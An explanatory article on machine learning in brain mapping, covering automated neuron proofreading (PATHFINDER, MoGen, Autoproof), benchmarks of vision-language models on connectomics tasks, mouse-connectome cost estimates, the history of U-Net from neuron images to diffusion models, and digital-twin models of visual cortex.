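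Proofreading corrects both kinds of error. Huang and colleagues at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia describe three tasks. In cleaving, proofreaders cut apart false merges. In focused proofreading, they accept or reject a possible join found by the software. In orphan linking, which is slower, they search without suggestions for the neuron that a loose fragment came from. Proofreaders don't try to fix every error, and usually aim for a level of completeness, the percentage of synapses for which both partners belong to identified neurons.

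Mouse neurons take much more proofreading than fly neurons. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of edits in FlyWire, the map of a female fly's brain, at about three million, or around 20 for each of its 140,000 neurons. For the mouse dataset MICrONS, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) cites more than a million manual fixes for about 1,500 comprehensively traced neurons, or nearly 700 each.

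### PATHFINDER and its synthetic neurons

PATHFINDER, which researchers at Google and Janelia introduced in 2025, automates part of proofreading. It starts from a deliberately over-split segmentation and searches through ways of joining the fragments. A classifier called SHAPE scores each proposed join by the shape of the result. Two axons that touch may look continuous where they meet, but joining them often makes an X, which a real axon seldom forms. SHAPE uses points sampled from the fragment's surface within a sphere 20 micrometres across, while a flood-filling network processes a fraction of a micrometre at a time and could easily miss the X.

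PATHFINDER's developers tested it on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex and measured an order of magnitude fewer errors than with the previous best method. They also projected that proofreaders could work up to 84 times faster, compared with earlier estimates of the labour a whole mouse brain would take.

SHAPE learns from axons that people have already checked, and there are not many of those. Rieger, Lueckmann and colleagues (2026), in *MoGen*, added artificial ones. They represented each fragment as 8,192 surface points and trained a generator by a method called flow matching. In training, a real fragment x₁ is mixed with a cloud of random points x₀:

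xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁

The generator receives the mixture and t, which lies between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the real fragment). It learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the fragment. To make a new shape, it starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in small steps.

The training data came from 1,795 mouse axons. SHAPE is trained on good examples, taken from checked axons, and bad ones, which researchers make by joining pieces of two different cells. Rieger and colleagues generated synthetic examples only of the bad kind, because a badly drawn false join is still correctly labelled "bad", while a badly drawn axon labelled "good" would train the classifier to accept mistakes. They replaced 10% of the bad examples with synthetic ones (about 5% of all training examples) and ran PATHFINDER with and without the change.

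Errors fell by 4.4%, from 0.7947 to 0.7595 per millimetre of axon. Most of the improvement came from fewer merge errors, according to *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026). The classifier's F1 score, which combines the share of good shapes it finds with the share of its "good" labels that are correct, rose from 93.9% with only real data to 94.6% when 10% of the bad examples were synthetic. It fell to 93.7% when half of them were synthetic and to 66.7% when all of them were.

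This is a proper ablation, which is rare in the history of exchange between the two fields, but it is small. The team trained three classifiers for each condition and put only the middle one through the full reconstruction, because that step is so resource-intensive. The 4.4% therefore rests on one reconstruction per condition, in one small volume of cortex, and it's hard to know how much of the effect another run would reproduce.

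### Learning from the proofreaders

Every correction a proofreader makes is a labelled example, but most projects had not used these to train models. Huang and colleagues did so in Autoproof. Their main network takes as input a cube of tissue about one micrometre wide around a possible join, with the two candidate fragments marked. A second model uses the fragments' wider shape, and a third compares their synaptic partners, since two pieces of one neuron should have similar connections. They trained the system on 40,000 proofreading decisions from the male fly project and tested it on 20,000 others.

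Autoproof offered 90% of the value of focused proofreading for 20% of the work. In a batch of 10,000 suggested joins, about 2,000 are right. Autoproof flags about 2,000, of which roughly 1,800 are correct, so a person who checks only the flagged joins finds 90% of the true ones after looking at a fifth of the batch. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because a person still approves every join. However, the saving is an estimate from test scores, and nobody timed proofreaders with and without the system.

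Huang and colleagues then ran the network on about a million orphan fragments and accepted 200,000 joins without human review, at a threshold where they expected fewer than 3% to be wrong. Several thousand joins could still be false. A person links about 200 orphans a day, so the same work would have taken four person-years. The joins raised the map's completeness by 1.3 percentage points. Nobody would otherwise have examined these fragments, so the automatic joins improved the map but did not reduce the project's wage bill.

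*Probe-EM* (2026) checks proposed joins without task-specific training and reports a 33.4% cut in manual proofreading time. That is far less impressive than 84-fold, but it measures proofreading time on a real dataset and doesn't depend on extrapolation to a whole brain. Other tools address false merges. *Global Neuron Shape Reasoning with Point Affinity Transformers* (2025) predicts whether any two points on a traced shape belong to the same cell, and *ContactCut* (2026) selects the contacts at which to separate wrongly joined cells.

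### General models against small specialists

All these systems are specialized. *ConnectomeBench* (Brown, Kirjner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept images, could do the job with no special training. The researchers showed models including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three views of a traced shape and asked what it was, whether two pieces belonged together, and whether a shape contained a false merge.

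The models did surprisingly well at naming shapes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82% on mouse data, against 59% for ResNet-50, a standard image network that the team fine-tuned for the task. These are balanced accuracies, which average the score for each type of answer, so a model gains nothing by always giving the most common one. Given two candidate pieces to attach, o4-mini chose correctly about 80% of the time. The models were generally poor at spotting merge errors, and the best of them still did worse than human experts.

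In June 2026, Brown, Farkas and colleagues released a much larger collection in *ConnectomeBench2*, with 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly. They trained a single vision transformer on it, using both microscope images and traced shapes, and the model matched human accuracy on split and merge errors across the four species.

In September 2026, Li and colleagues used this collection to compare newer general models with specialized ones. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 four worked examples before each question. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a mid-sized open model, and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small image network, on a few thousand examples per task.

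| Balanced accuracy, % (chance is 50) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | ConvNeXt-Tiny, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, split errors | 74.1 | 76.4 | 93.3 | 94.9 |
| Mouse, merge errors | 65.7 | 68.0 | 84.6 | 85.9 |
| Fly, split errors | 74.4 | 66.4 | 86.6 | 90.1 |
| Fly, merge errors | 67.7 | 61.9 | 80.1 | 79.7 |

The general models score far lower, but they were tested without fine-tuning, were given a single composite image and had to answer in one word. A human proofreader can use software to rotate the shape and follow the fibre to the next junction, and an AI agent with the same software might do better than these scores suggest. Both companies have since released stronger models.

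General training did help when models were tested on new species. Li and colleagues took models fine-tuned on mouse and fly and tested them on human and zebrafish tissue. The best fine-tuned language model and the best specialist were about equal on split errors, but on merge errors the open model Gemma 4 12B scored 77.3% on human tissue and 82.7% on zebrafish, against 66.9% and 74.7% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. That advantage may be worth the extra computing for a laboratory that is starting on a new animal and has no corrections to train on yet.

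A model that scores well on these benchmarks may still be unable to proofread a brain unaided. The benchmarks use sites where an expert made a correction, along with matched controls, so the model doesn't have to find the sites itself. In a whole brain, most sites contain no error. Suppose one site in 100 contains a merge error and a model is right 90% of the time, both on sites with errors and on sites without them. Out of 10,000 sites, it would find 90 of the 100 errors and raise 990 false alarms.

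### The maps so far

FlyWire, finished in 2024, maps the whole brain of an adult female fly. Its automatic segmentation needed an estimated 33 person-years of proofreading by teams from more than 76 laboratories, 287 researchers and public volunteers, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. Gillet and colleagues say the proofreading took about five calendar years. Each person-year yielded more than 4,000 neurons. Sebastian Seung, who co-led the project, said nobody could have made the map by hand.

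MICrONS covers a much smaller fraction of its animal's brain than FlyWire does, but unlike FlyWire, it includes recordings of neural activity from the same animal. Before killing the mouse, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons as it watched videos, and other researchers have since trained models to predict that activity. The tissue contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Software traced all of it, but people have not yet proofread most of the tracing.

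The male fly map of September 2026 is the largest by number of neurons. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, report more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, mapped through a ten-year partnership. Their team's 2020 record was 25,000 neurons, about half a female fly's brain. The new map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that drive the muscles. They can also compare the sexes, and have found that some neurons have extra branches in the male.

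Huang and colleagues report 300 million predicted synapses for the same animal, more than twice the published number of connections. The most likely explanation is that the smaller number excludes synapses with a partner on an unidentified fragment. If so, more than half the detected synapses are missing from the finished diagram, most of them on fine twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron.

### What a mouse brain would cost

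Rieger and colleagues estimate that their 4.4% improvement would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. They started with an estimate of 300,000 person-years, divided it by PATHFINDER's factor of 84, and took 4.4% of what was left:

300,000 ÷ 84 × 0.044 ≈ 157

If labour is proportional to errors, the same sum run backwards gives the work that remained before the improvement:

157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years

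This repeats the calculation 300,000 ÷ 84, so it can't independently support either number. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Rieger and colleagues took their 300,000 from *Scaling Connectomics*, a 2023 report for the British medical charity Wellcome, and call it the lower of the report's estimates. Wellcome's own summary of the report gives about 100,000. Starting from that figure, the remaining work would be about 1,200 person-years, of which MoGen would save 52.

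The published costs in money vary even more, although nearly all of them cite the same report.

| Source | Cost of one mouse connectome |
|---|---|
| *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* | $1 billion or more for proofreading |
| Asimov Press | About $10 billion and 15 years in total |
| Payne | $7–21 billion for proofreading, plus about $1.1 billion for imaging, alignment and segmentation |
| Payne and colleagues | Tens of billions of dollars for tracing |

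Wages account for part of the spread. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assumes outsourced proofreaders at $10 an hour, or roughly $20,000 a year, which would put 100,000 person-years at $2 billion. The range in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) corresponds to 100,000 to 300,000 person-years at $70,000 each. The estimates also differ in how much of each neuron they cover. The *State of Brain Emulation Report* allows 40 hours and $400 to proofread the local axon of one pyramidal cell, a common type with especially fine and extensive branches. At that rate, proofreading the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $28 billion, but many neurons are easier to proofread, and a pyramidal cell's distant branches would cost extra.

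All of these estimates either predate PATHFINDER or do not account for it. At $70,000 a year, 3,600 person-years of proofreading would cost about $250 million. Payne puts imaging at $300 million, and alignment and segmentation at $400 million a year for two years. Proofreading would then fall from around nine-tenths of the budget to less than a fifth, and computing would be the largest expense.

The proofreading work may not fall that far. A cubic millimetre of cortex holds several kilometres of fibre. At four kilometres per cubic millimetre and 0.76 errors per millimetre of fibre, a brain of 500 cubic millimetres would contain about 1.5 billion errors. The roughly 3,400 person-years left after MoGen would allow 16 seconds for each. Janelia's proofreaders take over two minutes to link an orphan, and at that speed the job would take about 30,000 person-years. Yes-or-no checks are quicker than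 orphan linking, and people can ignore many errors on tiny twigs, so the true figure is probably between 3,400 and 30,000. Even 30,000 person-years would be a tenth of the estimate that Rieger and colleagues started with.

### Barcodes and expanded tissue

Another way to reduce proofreading is to make neurons easier to tell apart. In the grey images from an electron microscope, neighbouring neurons look much alike. PRISM, a method from the non-profit research organisation E11 Bio, marks each neuron with its own combination of proteins. Researchers inject a mouse's brain with a mixture of viruses, each carrying the gene for one of 18 marker proteins. The viruses infect cells at random, so each neuron makes a random subset of the proteins, with 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 non-empty subsets possible.

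The markers are visible under a light microscope, and expansion microscopy makes the image sharp enough to show synapses. Researchers embed the tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly, in this case to five times its original width. An ordinary microscope can then resolve details of about 35 nanometres. The team stained and washed the tissue seven times to read all 18 markers, plus five proteins found at synapses.

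Payne and colleagues tried this on 10 million cubic micrometres of mouse hippocampus. Four-fifths of the cells had a unique barcode. With the barcodes, software traced neurons eight times further before making an error than it did with a single-colour image of the same expanded tissue. It could also reconnect a fibre across a gap where tissue was missing, which is very hard to do from shape alone. The test did not include electron microscopy or PATHFINDER, and the gain applies only to neurons that the viruses had labelled.

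The volume was also only about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. In 2024 Payne predicted a 100-fold cut in cost and a complete mouse connectome within five years, with sample volumes growing tenfold each year. Payne works for the developer and was looking for partners, so the prediction is better read as a target than a forecast.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) showed that expansion can work without barcodes. The team expanded mouse tissue about 16-fold, applied a general protein stain and used deep learning to trace the cells. Januszewski and Jain were among the authors, so the group behind flood-filling networks is working with both light and electron microscopes. Light microscopes are cheaper and can show which molecules are present, but electron microscopy has a longer record and has produced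 all the large maps.

### Limits that better tracing does not remove

Faster tracing does not speed up the slow physical steps, such as imaging. MICrONS used five microscopes for six months to image a little under one cubic millimetre. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 1,350 microscope-years, or 270 microscopes running for five years. Newer microscopes that scan with many beams at once are faster, but a project would still have to buy them. The images of a whole mouse brain would fill about a million terabytes, according to *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 proposal to map one. Payne estimates that storing them in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion and suggests compressing the data as it comes off the microscopes.

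Tissue preparation may be the harder problem. The obstacles listed in *The Mind of a Mouse* include staining nearly a cubic centimetre of brain evenly and then slicing it without losing a section. Payne and colleagues say that nobody has yet traced neurons through a full millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions, and a mouse brain would require this about 500 times over. Software can't recover the part of an axon that was in a lost section, although barcodes might help to find the same axon again on the other side.

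A finished connectome also leaves out much of what determines how a brain behaves. It shows where the synapses are, but electron microscope images don't directly identify the receptors and ion channels that control how each cell responds. Machine learning can recover some of this missing information, for example by inferring a fly neuron's chemical messenger from the appearance of its synapses. These inferences are still rough. When Huang and colleagues tried to detect merge errors by finding neurons that seemed to release two different messengers, the predictions were too noisy to be useful.

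A wiring map does not show neural activity, so researchers have to record it beforehand in the same animal, as MICrONS did. Wellcome's report argues that even a complete mouse connectome would need many smaller companion maps from tissue with recorded activity or labelled molecules. Larval zebrafish make this easier because they are transparent and their brains are small enough to record and then map whole. Google's team and its collaborators have released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring for a single fish.

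## A traced case: from neuron images to image generators and back

Most of the programs that trace neurons came to neuroscience from machine learning. U-Net, the network many of them use to find cell boundaries, also moved from neuroscience into machine learning. Researchers at the University of Freiburg published it in 2015 and first tested it on neuron images. Five years later, other researchers used the design to remove noise from pictures, and it became the core of Stable Diffusion and other early image generators. Papers and public scores document most of these steps, so readers can check what neuroscience contributed.

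### Finding membranes

Finding the boundaries between cells is harder than finding dark lines, because structures inside the cell have membranes too and the stain fades in places. In the early 2000s, convolutional networks mostly gave one label to a whole image, but this task needed a label for every pixel. Training examples were also scarce, since an expert had to draw every boundary by hand.

Jain, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Learning of Image Restoration with Convolutional Networks*, trained a network to output an image, a cleaned-up map of the cells. On their data, the network outperformed the standard statistical methods and brightness thresholding, which did about as well as each other. The network had 34,041 adjustable weights, according to Lee, Turner and colleagues (2019) in *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images*. They call connectomics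 one of the first fields to use convolutional networks for pixel-by-pixel prediction. Sebastian Seung is an author of both papers.

Viren Jain and Seung then tried the approach on ordinary photographs. For *Natural Image Denoising with Convolutional Networks*, they added random noise to clean pictures and trained a network to recover the originals. In one version, they varied the noise strength between examples. The networks scored slightly higher on average than the best existing methods, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each output pixel depended on a patch only 20 to 24 pixels wide. Jain and Seung suggested shrinking and re-enlarging the image inside the network so that each pixel could draw on a larger area.

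This paper has similarities to diffusion models, which were later trained on noise of varying strength, and to U-Net, which shrinks and re-enlarges images. These similarities don't establish that the paper influenced either one, and U-Net's short reference list includes neither of the group's papers.

### The 2012 challenge

Other researchers were sceptical of the 2007 work, as Arganda-Carreras, Turaga and colleagues (2015) recall in *Crowdsourcing the creation of image segmentation algorithms for connectomics*. Few people outside the laboratories that made the images were working on the problem. To attract more, Ignacio Arganda-Carreras, Seung and two others organised a public competition for the 2012 International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging (ISBI). They released 30 consecutive images from the nerve cord of a fruit fly larva, each 512 × 512 pixels, with the boundaries drawn in. The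 rules, on ImageJ's page for the *Segmentation of neuronal structures in EM stacks challenge*, allowed entrants to train only on these images. Entrants submitted boundary maps for 30 more images, for which the organisers kept the correct boundaries secret.

Thirteen teams entered before the deadline. The winners, Cireşan, Giusti and colleagues at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, had never worked with electron microscope images. *Deep Neural Networks Segment Neuronal Membranes in Electron Microscopy Images* describes their method, which classified each pixel separately. A convolutional network took a square window of 65 or 95 pixels a side, centred on the pixel, and estimated the probability that the pixel was membrane. Thirty images gave them three million training examples, half of them membrane. They also flipped and rotated the windows, and averaged the outputs of four networks.

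The organisers scored entries in three ways. Pixel error measures how many pixels have the wrong label. Rand error measures how often an entry differs from the answer key on whether two pixels belong to the same cell. Warping error counts the splits and mergers.

| Error (lower is better) | Second human observer | Cireşan and colleagues, 2012 | Cireşan and colleagues, as listed in March 2015 | U-Net, March 2015 |
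|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping, per million | 344 | 434 | 420 | 353 |
| Rand, per thousand | 27 | 48 | 50.4 | 38.2 |
| Pixel, per thousand | 67 | 60 | 61.3 | 61.1 |

Cireşan and colleagues reported that theirs was the only entry to beat a second human observer on pixel error, but their results list another team at 65, which is also below the human's 67. They also call pixel error "clearly not a suitable indicator" of quality here. Moving a border by one pixel changes many labels without harming the tracing, while a one-pixel hole in a border can join two neurons. The human observer was well ahead on the two better measures.

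Even the lead on pixel error may be weak evidence of skill. Arganda-Carreras and colleagues later noticed that the second observer had drawn thicker borders than the first. When they thinned everyone's borders to about one pixel and recalculated the Rand scores, no algorithm beat the second observer. Border width also accounted for most of the apparent progress over the following 20 months. Thinning alone raised the IDSIA entry's score from 0.944 to 0.978 (1 is perfect), and the best entry from that period scored 0.979.

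Arganda-Carreras and colleagues write that by 2014 convolutional networks had become the dominant method for finding boundaries in these images. They suggest that the ISBI competition result was the turning point.

### How U-Net works

The sliding window was slow. Two neighbouring 95-pixel windows share 94 of their 95 columns, so the network repeated nearly all of its work at every step. A larger window gave more context, but it needed more pooling, which blurs the exact position of things. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015), in *U-Net*, replaced the window with a network that processes a large tile in one pass:

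1. The network receives a tile of 572 × 572 pixels. Two layers of 3 × 3 filters turn it into 64 feature maps, each of which records where one kind of local pattern occurs.
2. On the contracting path, the network keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height, and applies two more layers with twice as many filters. It does this four times. Each value at the bottom then depends on a patch of 140 × 140 pixels.
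3. On the expanding path, the network doubles the width and height and halves the number of maps, again four times. After each doubling it stacks the result with a copy of the maps from the same level of the contracting path. This copy is called a skip connection. Two more layers of filters combine the two sets.
4. A last layer scores each pixel as membrane or cell interior. The output is 388 × 388 pixels, because the network makes predictions only where it has the full surroundings.

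The skip connections carry over feature maps that still hold the positional detail lost when the network shrinks the image. One pixel in the ISBI images is 4 nanometres wide, so a membrane is about two pixels thick. At the bottom of the network, neighbouring values are 16 pixels apart, so they can show that a membrane runs through an area but not precisely where.

Thirty images are very few for a network of this size, so Ronneberger and colleagues made more by distorting the ones they had. They shifted the points of a coarse 3 × 3 grid by random amounts, typically about 10 pixels, and stretched the image smoothly to fit. The distorted images were realistic because tissue deforms in this way.

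They also made mistakes in narrow gaps more expensive. In the training loss, each pixel has a weight:

w = w_c + 10 · exp(−(d₁ + d₂)² / 2σ²), with σ ≈ 5

Here d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two nearest cells, and w_c corrects for one class being more common than the other. A pixel in a narrow gap, one pixel from each cell, gets an extra weight of 10 × exp(−4/50) ≈ 9.2. A pixel ten pixels from each gets only about 0.003. This directly addresses the problem of the one-pixel hole, which barely changes pixel error.

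In March 2015, U-Net had the lowest warping error on the leaderboard, though other entries did better on Rand and pixel error. It beat the IDSIA network on all three measures, but only negligibly on pixel error. Its lead over IDSIA on Rand error was 12 per thousand. Thinning the borders had improved IDSIA's own score by 34 per thousand, so border width could account for the whole lead. The gain in speed is less debatable. U-Net trained in 10 hours and segmented an image in under a second on one graphics processor, while Cireşan and colleagues needed several days of training and then 20 to 60 seconds per image on four processors.

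Ronneberger and colleagues did not remove the skip connections, the distortions or the border weights one at a time, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

### From membranes to pictures

A diffusion model learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise. In the version that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published in 2020, training mixes a real picture x₀ with random noise ε:

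xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Over 1,000 steps, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. The network receives the mixture xₜ and the step number t, and learns to predict the noise ε. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

Ho and colleagues used a U-Net with attention layers added at one of the coarser levels, and cited the 2015 paper. They took the layout from PixelCNN++, an image generator that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. Its developers had noted that it resembled U-Net and some earlier generative models.

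Removing noise, like finding membranes, requires both context and detail. A bright dot might be noise or the reflection in an eye, and the network can distinguish them only by using the face around it. Its output must also be exact at every pixel. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 separate noise values, and because they are random, no network can compress them. Ho and colleagues' network for pictures of this size holds only 32,768 numbers at its narrowest point (8 × 8 positions with 512 values each), so most of the noise has to reach the output through the skip connections.

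An experiment in *Denoising autoencoder with modulated lateral connections learns invariant representations of natural images* (Rasmus, Raiko and Valpola, 2014) supports this explanation. The researchers trained small networks, each with a million weights, to remove noise from patches of photographs, with and without connections from the shrinking half to the rebuilding half. Without the connections, the best two-layer network had a second layer as large as the first, since all the detail had to pass through it. With the most effective type of connection, the best second layer was only 3% as large as the first, and the network removed noise more accurately.

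In 2022, Robin Rombach and colleagues made the method need much less computation with latent diffusion. A separate network first compresses a 512 × 512 picture to a 64 × 64 grid with four values per position, which reduces the number of values by a factor of 48. The U-Net then removes noise from this grid. Stable Diffusion, released the same year, works this way.

Transformers began to replace U-Net almost at once. In December 2022 William Peebles and Saining Xie cut the compressed picture into patches, treated them as tokens and found that U-Net's structure was not crucial for good results. A transformer keeps every patch in its place and lets each one use information from all the others, so it doesn't have to shrink the picture to get context. That same year, Fan Bao and colleagues found that their transformer could do without the shrinking and enlarging but still needed long skip connections.

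Stable Diffusion 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora, both announced in early 2024, use transformers, as do Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 from 2025. Older image generators still use U-Nets, which also remain common in microscopy.

### Back to neurons

MoGen, which generates synthetic neuron fragments, brought this family of methods into connectomics. It uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Viren Jain, who led the 2007 work on membranes, is one of its four authors.

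The network inside MoGen is a transformer, so the generative method returned to neuroscience without U-Net, which neuroscientists had been using all along. Lee and colleagues report that by 2019 the best boundary detectors all used U-Net or a variant, and one had 84 million weights, about 2,500 times as many as the network of 2007.

Rieger and colleagues ran into the old difficulty of combining context with detail. Their transformer summarised the whole fragment well, but each point entered that summary without information about the points next to it, and some generated neurons had disconnected pieces. The team then gave each point the relative positions of its nearest neighbours, which reduced a score for the mismatch between real and generated shapes from 4.27 to 3.54.

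### Would machine learning have got there anyway?

A network like U-Net would probably have appeared without the work on neuron images, and not much later than it did, because U-Net's direct ancestor came from general computer vision. Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014), in *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, converted networks that label whole photographs into networks that label every pixel. Their first version produced one prediction for every 32 pixels, so they added links from earlier layers to combine information about what an object is with information about where it is. Ronneberger and colleagues say that they built on this design. Long and colleagues mention Cireşan's network, but as one of several that relied on slow patch-by-patch training. They trace whole-image networks back to systems from the 1990s that read strings of digits and found address blocks on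 envelopes.

Other groups published similar designs within months. In *SegNet* (2015), Badrinarayanan, Handa and Cipolla paired a shrinking network with an enlarging one to label road and indoor scenes. They had submitted the work to a conference in November 2014. *Learning Deconvolution Network for Semantic Segmentation* (2015) describes another mirrored pair. The connections that Rasmus and colleagues tested came from *From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014), which proposed them to let the higher layers discard detail.

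These designs are not interchangeable. SegNet passes across only the positions of the largest values, which is enough for labelling a road but would lose most of the noise that a diffusion model has to predict. *FlowNet* (Fischer, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2015) describes the closest match to U-Net, a network that copies whole feature maps across to estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. It appeared in April 2015, a month before U-Net, but Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox worked on both, so it isn't independent evidence. It does show that people who wanted to measure motion in video had reason to build the same kind of network. The first diffusion model, which Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published in 2015, also combined several image scales without using U-Net. Image generators would very likely have had a suitable network in 2020 even if nobody had organised the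 ISBI challenge.

Neuroscience supplied a problem, labelled images and a public score, rather than knowledge about brains. U-Net does make use of the facts that tissue stretches and that cells press against each other. But nothing in it depends on how neurons compute, apart from what all convolutional networks took from earlier vision research. Cireşan and colleagues did borrow one idea from the biology of vision. They blurred the edges of each window because the human eye sees most sharply at the centre of gaze. U-Net dropped the windows, and the blurring with them.

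The case therefore gives only weak support for funding theories of the brain in the hope of better AI, and stronger support for publishing hard, well-labelled scientific problems. Those problems need not come from neuroscience, since U-Net's largest improvements over other methods in the 2015 paper were on light microscope images of cultured cancer cells. On one of those datasets, with 20 partly labelled training images, its outlines overlapped the correct ones by 77.5%, against 46% for the next best method.

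## Prediction tests: what AI models can and cannot predict about brain activity

Neuroscientists use machine learning to trace how neurons connect and to predict how they behave. Some train a network on brain recordings and then use it as a tool, for example in place of an animal in experiments or to turn a paralysed person's brain activity into words. Others take a network that engineers built for other purposes and test how closely its internal activity matches a brain's, to find out whether better AI is also a better model of the brain. Both groups hold back some of the recordings and score the model on how well it predicts them.

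### How researchers score a prediction

Suppose researchers want to compare an image-recognition network with one neuron in a monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They show the same pictures to the monkey and the network. Then they fit a linear map from the units in one layer of the network, x₁ to xₙ, to the neuron's response:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

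The usual fitting method, ridge regression, looks for the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + α · Σw²

A layer may have tens of thousands of units, while the monkey may have seen only a few thousand pictures. Without the penalty, the map could fit those pictures perfectly by chance and fail on new ones.

Take a toy network with two units and a fitted map of ŷ = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂. The researchers test it on four pictures that they did not use for fitting:

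| Picture | x₁ | x₂ | Predicted response | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 16 ÷ √(20 × 30) ≈ 0.65. Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because a neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears. Researchers estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by showing some pictures many times and measuring how well the responses agree. In the monkey recordings used by *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), the median ceiling was 0.71 in one animal and 0.83 in the other. Dividing by the ceiling would turn a raw correlation of 0.65 into 0.65 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.92 for the first monkey and 0.65 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.78 for the second.

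These scores are easy to overinterpret. A normalised correlation of 0.7 means that the model accounts for only about half of the predictable variation (0.7² = 0.49). The score also depends on the map, not just the network. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) compared over 600 networks on eight sets of recordings. Using more brain data to fit the map raised the scores most, even though this doesn't change the network.

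### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

A digital twin is a model that predicts how a particular brain or brain area responds to new inputs. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes one for the visual cortex of mice watching videos. It has four parts. One uses eye tracking to infer what the mouse can see of the screen, and another takes in the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which affect how strongly its neurons respond. The core, which does most of the computation, combines convolutions over space and time with a recurrent network, whose loops retain information from earlier frames. The last part predicts each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the core's features at one point in the picture.

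A recording session lasts only about an hour and yields too little data to train a large network well. The team therefore borrowed pretraining from language models. They trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. For each new mouse, they froze the core and fitted only the other three parts.

Control models trained from scratch on each new mouse needed more than 60 minutes of recordings to pass a median score of 0.65 in every mouse, while models with the shared core needed less than 30. The shared core also helped with unfamiliar stimuli. After training on natural videos alone, models with the core could predict responses to drifting striped patches with a score above 0.55 using 16 minutes of data from the new mouse, while the controls needed more than an hour.

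The network's design had a fairly small effect on accuracy. Removing the eye-tracking part lowered accuracy by 2.3%, and removing the behavioural part lowered it by 2.8%. Convolutions over time added less than 1%. Wang and colleagues credit most of the improvement over earlier models to the amount of data.

The twin was particularly useful for MICrONS, the project that mapped the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Mapping the wiring required killing the mouse, and each recording session had yielded only about 42 minutes of suitable training data. With the shared core, median scores for those sessions rose from 0.48–0.65 to 0.58–0.76. Researchers can now show the model stimuli that the mouse never saw and relate the predicted responses to the mouse's actual wiring. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons with similar responses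 to natural videos tend to connect to each other, even when they are in different visual areas.

A model also allows experiments that would take too long in an animal. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* combined part of each neuron's preferred image with 10,000 different picture fragments and used a model to predict the neuron's responses. At half a second per picture, showing them all to a live mouse would take 83 minutes for a single neuron.

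Researchers who study a digital twin risk learning something about the model that isn't true of the mouse. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared eight designs for a mouse digital twin. Two of them predicted neural activity about equally well, with scores of 0.527 and 0.533, but the orientation of a pattern could be read out from one with 77.6% accuracy and from the other with only 61.4%. Overall, better predictors tended to do better on such tests, so the prediction score is informative, but it isn't enough to determine what a twin represents. Findings from a twin therefore need to be checked in living animals.

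Other groups use AI to propose the stimuli. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) turns a description of what a monkey neuron prefers, such as dark rounded objects with shiny highlights, into prompts for an image generator. If the description is right, the new pictures should produce high predicted responses. Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce used the responses of living neurons to guide the generator. They showed monkeys generated pictures for a tenth of a second each and adjusted the generator towards whatever made the neuron fire more (John, 2026, *Kempner Researchers Harness Generative AI to Reveal What Neurons “Want”*). Neurons early in the visual pathway responded best to swirling textures, while those in posterior IT cortex also responded strongly to objects.

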